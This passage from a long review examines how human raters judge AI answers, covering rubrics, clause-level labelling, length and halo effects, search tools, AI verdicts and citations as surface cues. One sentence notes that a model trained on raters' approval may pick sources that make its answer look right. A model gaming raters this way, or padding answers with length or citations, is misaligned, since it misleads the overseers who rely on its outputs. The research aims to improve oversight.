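The six-sentence answer that still recommends the fridge has the highest total score. Its two extra sentences add more to the total than the correction does, even though every sentence is labelled correctly. Dividing by the number of sentences puts the corrected answer ahead again, but a single true sentence then scores as well as the full corrected answer, and adding true sentences still dilutes the effect of the false one. A completeness score would favour the fuller answer, but it would also further reward longer answers.

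Wu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer on average. The accuracy model scored 86% of sentences positively, up from 76%, while the relevance model scored 43% of clauses positively, down from 64%. Answers may have grown because the lower weight can give a true sentence a positive reward even when it contains irrelevant clauses. For example, a true sentence with two irrelevant clauses earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses the relevance weight twice, for a total of −0.3 at a weight of 0.4 and 0.1 at a weight of 0.2. When the researchers removed the relevance model entirely, answers became 76% longer than with all three models, and the language model copied large parts of the passages.

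An average over many rules can also hide a serious violation. When Sparrow ranked several possible replies, it used the score

$$\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+e^{\bar p}} \times (q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n)^{1/n}$$

where p is the reply's preference score, p̄ is the average preference score, and q₁ to qₙ are the estimated probabilities that the reply follows each rule. Suppose there are 23 rules, and one reply has an average preference score and a 95% chance of following each rule. Its score is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A second reply is the same except that it has only a 5% chance of following one of the rules, which lowers the second factor to just 0.84. It would overtake the first reply if its preference score were about 0.28 higher, a gap at which raters would choose it 57% of the time. A slight preference would therefore be enough to outweigh an almost certain violation.

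Using the lowest rule probability instead of the average would prevent this, but a mistake by the rule model on a single rule could then block a good reply. The better method depends on how harmful a violation is and how reliable the rule model is.

Some fine-grained schemes include the overall preference in the total score. To compare GPT-4 with Reddit users, Sachdeva and colleagues added up the scores for factuality, relevance, completeness and references, plus one point for the answer that the expert preferred. That point was worth as much as the difference between a perfect factuality score and zero. GPT-4 had the higher total in all seven fields, but the experts preferred its answers 81% of the time and those preferences raised its total, so the total is not independent evidence that the preferences were justified.

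Rubric-based rewards, which use a separate list of criteria for each prompt, face the same problem. A specialist writes the list, and a person or a model checks each answer against it. For the question about bread, a rubric might give 5 points for explaining that a fridge speeds up staling, 3 for mentioning starch and 2 for recommending the freezer. Answer A would score 5 out of 10 despite its false advice, while the short and correct Answer B would score only 2.

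Unlike a count of true sentences, this rubric gives no points for padding that meets none of its criteria. But a longer answer has more chances to meet those criteria, and because the rubric has no deductions, mistakes don't lower its score. If the rubric also deducted 5 points for recommending the fridge, Answer A would fall to 0 and Answer B would win, as long as the grader noticed the false sentence.

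## Direct comparisons of decomposed and whole-answer judgments

Fine-grained labels can improve a trained model even when raters judge no better, so to test whether judging in parts helps raters, researchers need people to judge the same answers both in parts and as a whole. In two such studies, raters agreed more when they judged parts. In a study of lawyers, choices between whole answers came closer to the intended ranking than rubric scores did, but the answer meant to be better was almost always the longer one.

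### Judging summaries clause by clause

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of measuring how faithful a summary is to its source, using 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. Some raters gave each whole summary a single score. Others marked every clause as supported or unsupported by the source, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Three people judged each summary by each method. The table shows the average standard deviation of their scores on a 100-point scale.

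| Summaries | Whole-summary scores | Share of supported clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because a share varies less when more judgments go into it. If a rater marks each of n clauses as supported with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the score is

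$$100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A story summary has roughly 20 clauses. If raters tossed a coin to judge each clause, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, well below the 18.5 for people who read and scored whole summaries. So a small spread is poor evidence that raters judged well.

The clause method has the advantage that its scores mean the same thing to everyone. A score of 80 means that four clauses in five had support. When scoring a whole summary, two people who find the same errors might give it 60 and 80 because they disagree about how much those errors matter. Clause scores remove that disagreement, even if they don't help anyone find more errors.

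The two methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, but the whole-summary scores were less precise. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the whole-summary scores for stories came from an earlier project with different freelancers, and the clause raters could see highlighted passages from the source.

In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues planted false clauses in story summaries. Raters who saw no highlights classified 93% of clauses correctly, but the researchers did not collect whole-summary judgments for comparison. The raters took a median of about 41 seconds per clause, or about 14 minutes for a 20-clause summary.

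Judging a random half of the clauses would halve that time. The resulting scores ranked summaries in much the same order as the full scores (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), although the spread between raters grew by 30–40%. This shortcut suits summaries with many errors, because a rater who sees half the clauses will miss a single false clause half the time.

### Questions written for each prompt

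*LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) proposes evaluating answers with "unit tests", a term borrowed from software. Each test is a question about one property of an answer, such as whether it mentions a particular regulation. In a small experiment, 15 experienced annotators compared pairs of answers to 20 queries. One group just chose the better answer. Another first assessed both answers against a general quality specification. The third first answered four to eight unit tests per query, which four other annotators had written.

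The reported figures are consistent with groups of five raters and with agreement measured as the share of raters who side with the majority. The last row of the table shows the average agreement expected if each of the five raters chose by coin toss.

| Method | Share siding with the majority | Kappa | Unanimous queries | Queries split three to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 71% | 0.04 | 3 | 12 |
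| General specification first | 80% | 0.32 | 7 | 7 |
| Unit tests first | 86% | 0.52 | 11 | 5 |
| Coin tosses | 69% | 0 | 1.25 | 12.5 |

The 71% agreement is barely above the 69% expected from coin tosses, which is why kappa is only 0.04. Preference raters usually agree more than this, so perhaps the pairs were unusually close or the annotators did not know what "better" meant. Either way, such low initial agreement leaves more room for improvement. The general specification accounts for more than half of the rise in kappa, so much of the benefit may come from telling people what to look for rather than from tests tailored to each query.

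With only five people in each group, one or two can also noticeably affect the group's agreement. If two of the five had chosen at random, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.3, however well the other three agreed. Using more people, or having each person use every method with different queries for each, would reduce this problem.

Even a reliable rise in agreement would not show that the choices became more accurate. The annotators picked the answer that passed more tests 89% of the time, so their choices largely followed the views of the four people who wrote the tests. For the pair about 221, a good test would be "Does the answer check whether 13 divides 221?" Anyone could answer it and choose correctly, because the person who wrote the test has already found the error. If the test were "Does the answer explain its method?", raters would agree just as strongly but choose the false proof.

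### Lawyers scoring and comparing legal work

*JudgmentBench* compares rubrics with whole-answer choices on a larger scale and tries to establish in advance which answers are better. Its 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked for large American firms and took part pro bono. The other 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI and were typically paid $100 to $150 an hour. All 51 judged answers to realistic tasks, 30 in total, such as outlining a reply to a motion or advising a client on the restrictions that apply before a merger closes.

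For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers at each of three target levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The levels told it how well to aim to do on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. Because there were so many answers, lawyers working on the same task usually saw different texts. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of varying quality and found this one realistic.

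For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each of three levels. The lawyer scored all three with a rubric on one task, and on the next chose the better answer in each possible pair, with no ties allowed. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, which gave points for required elements and deducted points for faults such as invented material. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Whole-answer choice | Rubric |
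|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation compares the intended order of the three levels with the order obtained by pooling all the judgments on a task. It is 1 if the two orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. The second row of the table counts individual judgments, with equal rubric scores counting as half.

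A 13-point difference in the accuracy of individual judgments becomes a large difference in rank correlation because the rankings pool many judgments. Lawyers made about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If each choice is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right about 64% of the time. Adding judges helps both methods recover the intended order, but the more accurate method improves much faster.

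### Why the rubrics did so poorly

The rubrics may have agreed poorly with the intended order because of flaws in these particular rubrics. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on the same criterion, the answers earned equal points in about three-quarters of comparisons. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. A criterion such as naming the correct filing form can't separate three answers that all name it, even if one explains the consequences much better.

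The intended order may also be wrong in some cases, because it reflects what the researchers asked Claude to write, and a model asked for a "good" answer can produce one that is as useful as its "excellent" answer. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used to check the levels, preferred excellent to good answers in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate ones in 67. They deliberately chose a method that left some doubt, because obvious differences would have made the lawyers' choices too easy. A rubric that gives two answers the same score may therefore be right.

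Deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results, but they mattered when GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics. It gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones (an average of 10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 versus 1.9). On average, GPT-5.4 scored excellent answers above intermediate ones in only 37% of tasks, and in 83% after the researchers removed the deductions. Excellent answers were longer, which gave GPT-5.4 more to reward and more to fault.

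### Reversing which answer is longer

The answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A rater who always picked the longer answer without reading either would have scored 99.3%, compared with the lawyers' 66.9%. The original comparison therefore can't distinguish good judgment from a preference for length.

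Judging by the timing, many of the lawyers probably skimmed the answers. At 250 words a minute, they could read 480 words in 1.92 minutes. In about half of the pairs, the longer answer exceeded the shorter by more than 595 words, so the typical comparison left too little time to read even the extra words. Later comparisons did need less time, because each answer appeared in two pairs.

To examine length directly, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. Each pair kept its excellent answer, but Claude wrote a new good or intermediate answer that was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the old intermediate answer had 800, the new one would have about 2,200.

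| Pair | Judgments | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The researchers then divided the original preference into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

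Half the difference between 70.3% and 43.7% gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the 95% confidence interval for length's share runs from 43% to 94%.

The equations assume that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changes. The second assumption is doubtful because Claude wrote a new text. Length itself would account for about 53% of the original advantage if the extra words contained useful analysis that made lawyers 5 points more likely to choose the new answer, and about 78% if they were padding that made lawyers 5 points less likely to choose it.

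*JudgmentBench* does not call the 66% a bias, partly for this reason. A legal answer that covers more exceptions and competing interpretations usually needs more words, and Claude had to vary completeness, depth and nuance, among other qualities. The test shows that preferences follow length closely, but it does not show how much of that is a cue effect.

It still weakens the main result considerably. Under the model, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if length favoured neither answer, much closer to the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the lawyers did not score the lengthened answers with rubrics and the 12 who returned had followed the intended order more often than average. But the original 13-point gap cannot be taken as a measure of how much better people judge whole answers.

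The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. The intended better answer was nearly always the longer one, so lawyers chose the longer answer in about 67% of pairs, while rubric scores favoured it in about 54%. If length is mostly a surface cue, rubric scoring reduced its influence, but if length mostly reflects useful analysis, rubric scoring failed to credit that analysis.

Lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the intended better answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The senior lawyers may have judged less carefully, or they may have been better at recognising when the extra length added nothing. There were only seven of them, so a few people's habits could also explain the difference.

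### Clinicians who chose and scored

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices between language models' answers to medical questions. The raters were at least 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries, working in 76 specialties, and they did not know which model had written an answer. The same clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score meant a clinically significant failure.

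The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. The second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%, and one of the least preferred, Llama 3.3 70B, in 6.8%. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference rankings are a poor guide to safety. They report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the harmlessness failure rate, but the correlation across the 12 models in their main table is close to zero. The models also answered different questions, and some received more of the difficult cases with images, so the ranking is weak evidence of how people judge a particular pair.

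The 5,168 pairs with both choices and scores are more informative. The table shows how the chosen answer's score compared with the rejected one's.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, when clinicians gave two answers different harmlessness scores, they preferred the higher-scoring answer 93% of the time. For accuracy, the figure was 97%. The paper's title is therefore too strong for these pairs. Many other choices contain no information about safety because the two answers had equal scores and clinicians chose between them on some other basis.

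Length may also have influenced the choices, since preferred answers were systematically longer. Elhassan and colleagues predicted choices from different sets of features. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing, predictions from accuracy and harmlessness ratings scored 0.551, and predictions from a "surface" group of length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. But clinicians also rated clarity and completeness, and a medical answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. Counting completeness as a surface feature therefore makes presentation look more influential than these data can show.

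The choices and scores might also have matched closely because clinicians first decided which answer was better, then gave it higher scores for everything, including qualities they had not checked.

### Halo effects

A halo effect like this may also explain why raters in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues marked answers written for a different prompt as less factual and more self-contradictory. The researchers included these "distractors" to catch inattentive raters. Most raters were paying attention, since they scored the distractor lower overall than the ordinary answer next to it over 97% of the time.

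The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so the distractors should on average have contained no more factual errors or contradictions than the ordinary answers. Raters did not report more repetition, formatting errors or refusals in the distractors, so the bad impression did not affect every rating. Despite the instructions, some raters may have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", but that misunderstanding would not as easily explain why they reported contradictions within an answer.

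The pattern suggests that a halo affects ratings most when a quality is hard to check. Anyone can see whether an answer is a refusal, so the rater's general impression has little effect on that judgment. Checking for false statements takes longer, and a rater who skips it may judge from the general impression instead. In the same way, a favourable halo would lead raters to give a polished answer a high correctness rating without checking it.

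This limits what a developer gains by asking one person for several ratings. If a rater scores clarity, completeness and correctness from the same good impression, adding the scores counts that impression three times. It also makes the label look as though someone had checked the facts. Having a different rater score each quality would prevent one person's clarity rating from influencing their correctness rating, but each rater could still be impressed by the whole answer. Showing raters one sentence at a time would hide more of the polish but might remove context they need.

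Specific criteria, like specific instructions, probably leave less room for general impressions. A rater asked "Does the answer say that bread goes stale faster in a fridge?" has to look for that statement. The many ties in *JudgmentBench* fit this idea, since a strong halo effect from length should have given longer answers higher scores on many criteria.

### When each method does better

Judging an answer in parts is most useful when an error is in a particular sentence that the rater can check against a source. Having to mark every clause also keeps raters from stopping halfway through, as they often do when choosing between whole answers. But raters need enough time to judge every clause. With three minutes for 20 clauses, a rater has nine seconds for each and may guess at the later ones.

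Rubrics and unit tests depend on someone knowing beforehand what a good answer must contain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a scoring model whose results on RewardBench depended on the questions it was given. It scored 91.6% with one general question about helpfulness, 91.0% with eight equally weighted general questions, and 93.4% when the weights of those eight were fitted to human preferences. It scored only 81.8% with eight questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for each prompt. These scores come from a model, but a person who faithfully answers irrelevant questions would have the same problem.

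Choosing between whole answers suits qualities that are hard to list in advance, such as how persuasive a legal argument is or whether an email has the right tone. It is also faster, since a lawyer could make five comparisons in the time it took to score two answers with a rubric, about nine and a half minutes. How much those extra comparisons help depends on whether the raters share a bias towards length. If five lawyers judged independently at the rates in the reversal test, their majority would favour the excellent answer 84% of the time when it was longer, but only 38% of the time when it was shorter.

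Developers can use both methods on the same pair. Elhassan and colleagues rebuilt their ranking by reversing a clinician's choice whenever the same clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. Preferences about tone and clarity still count under this rule unless they conflict with those scores. The rule would have changed at most about 6% of the choices in the pairs they analysed, because clinicians rarely contradicted their own scores. If a clinician misses a dangerous dose, both the choice and the score will favour the wrong answer, and the rule will not reverse the choice.

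## Giving raters sources, search tools and explanations

If raters go by appearance because checking takes too much effort, they should check more when checking becomes easier. Researchers have tried to make it easier by showing people how an AI reached its answer, supplying search results and quotations, and training models to cite sources. Most of them measured accuracy or over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Neither measure directly shows how much length or polish sways a rater.

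### Checking a route through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues most directly varied how much effort it took to check an AI's answer, in five studies with 731 people recruited through Prolific. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right on 80% of mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Over-reliance was the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which would be 25% if they picked exits at random.

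The first study used grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Without a highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. In the second study, some people received the route in words ("left, left, up, right") and had to trace it on the maze themselves. In the fourth, people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer on the hard mazes. Participants normally earned $4 for 20 minutes, so 50 cents equalled two and a half minutes' pay.

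The table shows how much each change reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues give no unit for their estimates, but these are probably log-odds, because one comparison's interval extends past 150, which is impossible for a difference in percentages. The last column assumes log-odds and shows each change's effect on a typical person who had accepted half of the wrong suggestions before it.

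| Change | Mazes | Estimated reduction (95% interval) | Wrong suggestions accepted, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route → highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% |
| No route → highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% |
| No route → highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| Written route → highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| 1-cent bonus → 50-cent bonus | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |

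The highlighted route clearly helped on hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that it would also help on medium mazes, but the result was not clear enough to confirm this. They predicted no difference on easy mazes and count the result as support for that prediction, but the interval is wide enough to include the effect they found on hard mazes. The study therefore does not establish that highlighting helps more as mazes get harder. The comparison of written and highlighted routes is better evidence that the effort of checking matters, because both contained the same information. People who saw the written route accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who saw no route.

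In a small exploratory study, the highlighting turned blue wherever the AI's route continued after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, so people evidently don't follow an AI's advice when they can see that it is wrong. But the highlighting marked the mistake for them, and a developer who could mark the false sentence in an answer the same way would not need a rater to find it.

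The fifth study estimated how much pay participants would give up to make the AI's answer easier to check. They chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with the route shown for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice. On medium mazes, participants gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one. That was worth about 1.9 cents, or six seconds' pay at the study's basic rate. A developer could use the same method to find out how much effort a tool saves raters.

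### Why text is harder to check than a maze

A maze route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, but an explanation of why a medical claim is true can contain no visible mistake and still be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong route had a visible fault, and they acknowledge that real AI explanations are less perfect.

The researchers had tried a task closer to labelling in two earlier studies. People answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, and the AI highlighted the text containing its answer. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped both studies well before the planned number of participants.

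The researchers think five paragraphs were still too easy to search. Among people who received the longer passages without highlighting, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. That explanation fits the researchers' theory, but they chose the maze task partly because they could control its difficulty. The maze results show that a large change in the effort needed to check can change behaviour, while a highlighted phrase in a short text may save too little effort to matter.

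### Search tools for preference raters

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested tools in preference labelling itself. Their annotators judged pairs of answers under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. In the second, they also saw notes generated by a language model, including the type of task, the qualities the user probably wanted and guidelines for judging that pair. In the third, the full protocol, they could also use search engines and other language models. They had to search the web when a task involved fact-checking, and for code they had to have a language model run the program and check the result. They were not allowed to leave the decision entirely to a language model.

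The researchers started with a reward model trained on a seed dataset, then measured how much each set of new annotations improved its average score on several tests.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over seed model | Gain over conversation and answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new annotations (seed model) | 71.0 | – | – |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 | – |
| Generated notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
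| Full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 | +2.8 |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions, but labelled different pairs in each. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points. That difference could account for most of the 0.7-point gain from the notes, but not for the further 2.1 points from the full protocol.

The protocol gave annotators tools and also required their use, so easier checking alone may not explain the gain. Annotators might have ignored an optional search engine, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment may have done with only a few minutes for each pair. To separate the two effects, researchers could give all annotators the same tools and require only half to use them.

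Annotators could also have passed on a language model's opinion as their own. When the researchers separately had language models select the training pairs without human help, the score rose by only 0.1 points. Copying a model's verdict is therefore unlikely to explain the full protocol's gain, although the model that annotators used could run code, which a model that only reads two answers cannot do.

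Liu and colleagues do not report a cue effect for any of the three conditions, but they tested their finished reward models on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. Their main 8-billion-parameter model was right 97.0% of the time when style favoured the right answer and 86.5% when it favoured the wrong one, a gap of 10.5 points. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a gap of 35.5 points (90.3% against 54.8%).

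Both models learned from the same 26 million pairs, so how strongly a reward model responds to style depends on more than its labels. Language models and automatic filters also selected most of those pairs. The larger model's small gap therefore cannot be credited to people using search engines.

### Quotations or verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared tools that give raters material for their own judgment with tools that give them a judgment to accept. Raters decided whether single sentences from Google's chatbot were accurate, and the researchers scored their answers against the majority verdict of three specially trained raters. Everyone could search the web.

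The researchers built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches for evidence, selects quotations, explains what they show and gives a verdict. Ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or worked without help.

The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them, so they are a good test of over-reliance. The table shows raters' accuracy, and the 45% is calculated from the other figures.

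| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they made raters less accurate than people who worked alone. Raters saw warnings in several places on the screen that the information could be misleading, and the tutorial told them to be critical of it. These warnings may have reduced over-reliance but did not prevent it. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance. When raters saw the verdict by itself, the fall in accuracy was not statistically significant.

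An AI's verdict is also a cue that raters can follow without checking. Unassisted raters were 10 points more accurate on the sentences the AI got right than on those it got wrong, presumably because the former were easier for people too. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, the gap grew to about 41 points, so the AI's output strongly influenced their decisions. With the quotations, the gap was only 15 points. Blind trust may not explain all of the extra influence, since some raters may have read a wrong explanation carefully and found it convincing.

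The evidence that quotations raise accuracy is weaker than the evidence that verdicts mislead. The 6-point gain over unassisted raters (p = 0.023) was one of nine such comparisons, so there was a fair chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. Overall accuracy with quotations alone was not significantly higher than with quotations, reasoning and verdicts. The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts when the AI was wrong is much harder to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

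Search results without selected quotations did not help significantly (68.7%), even though raters who saw them spent the longest on each sentence. Selecting the quotations seems to have been what helped, because it saved raters from looking through pages of results. But every kind of help slowed raters down. A tool that makes checking easier may therefore increase the time per label, since people who would otherwise have guessed now have something worth reading. Raters with a short time limit might not be able to use it.

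In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared search engines with explanations written by language models as fact-checking aids in experiments with 80 crowdworkers. People relied too heavily on the explanations when these were wrong, and the researchers warn against using them instead of reading the retrieved passages. An explanation takes less effort to read than several passages, but readers still have to check it to verify the claim.

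### When showing a verdict pays off

Jain and colleagues' results can be used to estimate when a developer should show raters the AI's verdict. Let c be the share of sentences on which the AI is right. If raters responded to right and wrong output at the same rates as in the table, their accuracy in per cent would be

$$\text{with verdicts: } 86c + 45(1-c), \qquad \text{with quotations only: } 79.3c + 64(1-c)$$

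Raters would do better with the AI's verdicts than with quotations alone only if c were above about 0.74. Once c passed about 0.76, raters who saw the verdicts would be less accurate than the AI by itself. Showing them the verdict is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between those two values. The calculation is rough, because raters would probably also be more accurate on sentences that are easy for the AI.

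Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and sent only the other 280 of their 1,918 sentences to people. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Using the majority vote of unassisted raters for those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and using raters who saw quotations raised it to 91.3%.

Some of the last two points may come from practice, because the researchers opened the final quotation experiment to people who had taken part in earlier ones. They also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the benefit might be smaller on new data. Still, dividing the work this way leaves raters with about a seventh of the sentences, so a developer could give them much more time for each.

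### Better raters and bigger bonuses

Quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy when Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with raters from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The AI's complete output, including its confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI helped them less, but its mistakes could still mislead them. Some of the rise in unassisted accuracy may also have come from weaker raters leaving the pool.

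A bonus had less effect than in the maze study. Raters could double their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct. Raters working without help were hardly more accurate overall with the bonus (68.9%) than without it (67.3%). On the sentences that the AI got wrong, which were also harder for people, their accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without, a difference that was only just significant. When raters saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdicts, the bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the AI.

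Effort achieves more in the maze task, because someone who follows a highlighted route carefully will always find the wall it crosses. A rater who reads a wrong explanation carefully may still believe it, however large the bonus. The payment schemes also differed, with the maze study paying for each correct answer and Jain and colleagues paying nothing below 80%, a target that many raters may have considered out of reach on difficult sentences.

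### Answers that cite their own sources

A developer can train the model to include the evidence in its answer instead of giving raters a separate tool. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, which answers questions and supports its answers with quotations from web documents. When the model starts a quotation, the software allows it to produce only text that appears word for word in a retrieved document. This rules out the invented quotations that persuaded some of Wen and colleagues' raters, and nobody has to check that a quotation is real.

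Raters judged whether each GopherCite answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Checking support is much easier than checking whether the answer is true, because the rater only has to compare two pieces of text. But a rater can mark an answer as supported when it is false. For example, an answer might claim that a fridge stops bread going stale and quote a real page that says "Bread lasts longer in the fridge." A rater could reasonably mark the claim as supported, especially without knowing that the page was about mould rather than staleness. The page could also be wrong.

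The crowdworkers who compared answers for *WebGPT* (2021) could consult source documents, but Xu and colleagues object that people without expertise cannot be expected to understand such documents thoroughly or judge whether they are valid and relevant. They add that checking claims against the documents assesses only part of an answer.

Documents chosen to support an answer are also unlikely to show what it leaves out. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, two answers explained why people go bald on the top of the head. One attributed it to hormones and environmental factors, and the other offered a theory about hormones and tight skin. The specialist preferred the first but said both had missed a major cause, genetics. A crowdworker could confirm every statement in either answer from its sources without noticing that genetics was missing.

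Despite this objection, sources can still help non-experts catch an invented date or a citation that contradicts the claim beside it. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people without special training in fact-checking did better with quotations. But their evidence came from a separate system that had looked for it on both sides of a claim. When the model under evaluation chooses its own sources, it may favour those that make its answer look right, and training on raters' approval could strengthen that tendency.

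### Citations as a surface cue

Citations are meant to make answers easier to check, but raters can see them without opening them and may check less because they are there. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 24,000 conversations in which people compared language models that search the web, with about 12,000 votes for the better answer. The number of citations influenced these votes even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims attached to them. This resembles the Anthropic crowdworkers' preference for replies with broken web addresses.

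Users also generally preferred answers that cited community platforms. Miroyan and colleagues note that static encyclopedia pages are not always appropriate or reliable. Someone asking how a new phone performs may be right to prefer a discussion among its owners. But users can also recognise a familiar kind of website and favour the answer that cites it without reading the page.

The votes came from people using a public website, and paid raters told to open each link might behave differently. The finding also does not establish a cue effect as defined here, because an answer can be correct even if its citations are irrelevant, and answers with more citations may differ in other ways, such as length or detail.

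Adding citations can make an answer look better supported while making it slower to check. Suppose an answer has ten citations, three of which do not support the claims beside them. A rater who opens two at random has a 47% chance of missing all three (7/10 × 6/9). If opening and reading each source takes 30 seconds, checking all ten takes five minutes, compared with one minute for an answer with two citations. A rater who counts citations will still prefer the answer with ten.

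An experiment could test whether better tools reduce this effect. Researchers could show raters pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and attach four irrelevant citations to the right answer for some raters and to the wrong answer for others. The text would stay the same, so any change in raters' choices would come from the citations. Half of the raters would see the cited passage from each source beside the claim, while the other half would have to open the links. If the passages made raters more accurate but the irrelevant citations changed their choices just as much, easier checking would have helped raters find errors without reducing the citations' influence.

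## Giving raters AI critiques and debates

A citation gives raters a source to check, but they still have to find the error themselves. An AI critic can name it. For the long proof that 221 is prime, the critique could be "The proof never tests 13, and 13 × 17 = 221." A rater who would have missed the error can confirm it with one multiplication.

### Finding a flaw and confirming one

A rater has to check every claim to be sure that an answer is right, but finding one false claim is enough to show that it is wrong. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, one of them false, and each takes 30 seconds to check. Checking them all takes ten minutes, but if a critic points out the false one, the rater can confirm the error in 30 seconds.

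Critiques save raters less work when the flaw is hard to confirm. If the critique is that a summary omits something important, the rater may have to read much of the source to judge whether the omission matters. A bug that depends on many lines of a program is also hard to confirm, even after someone describes it.

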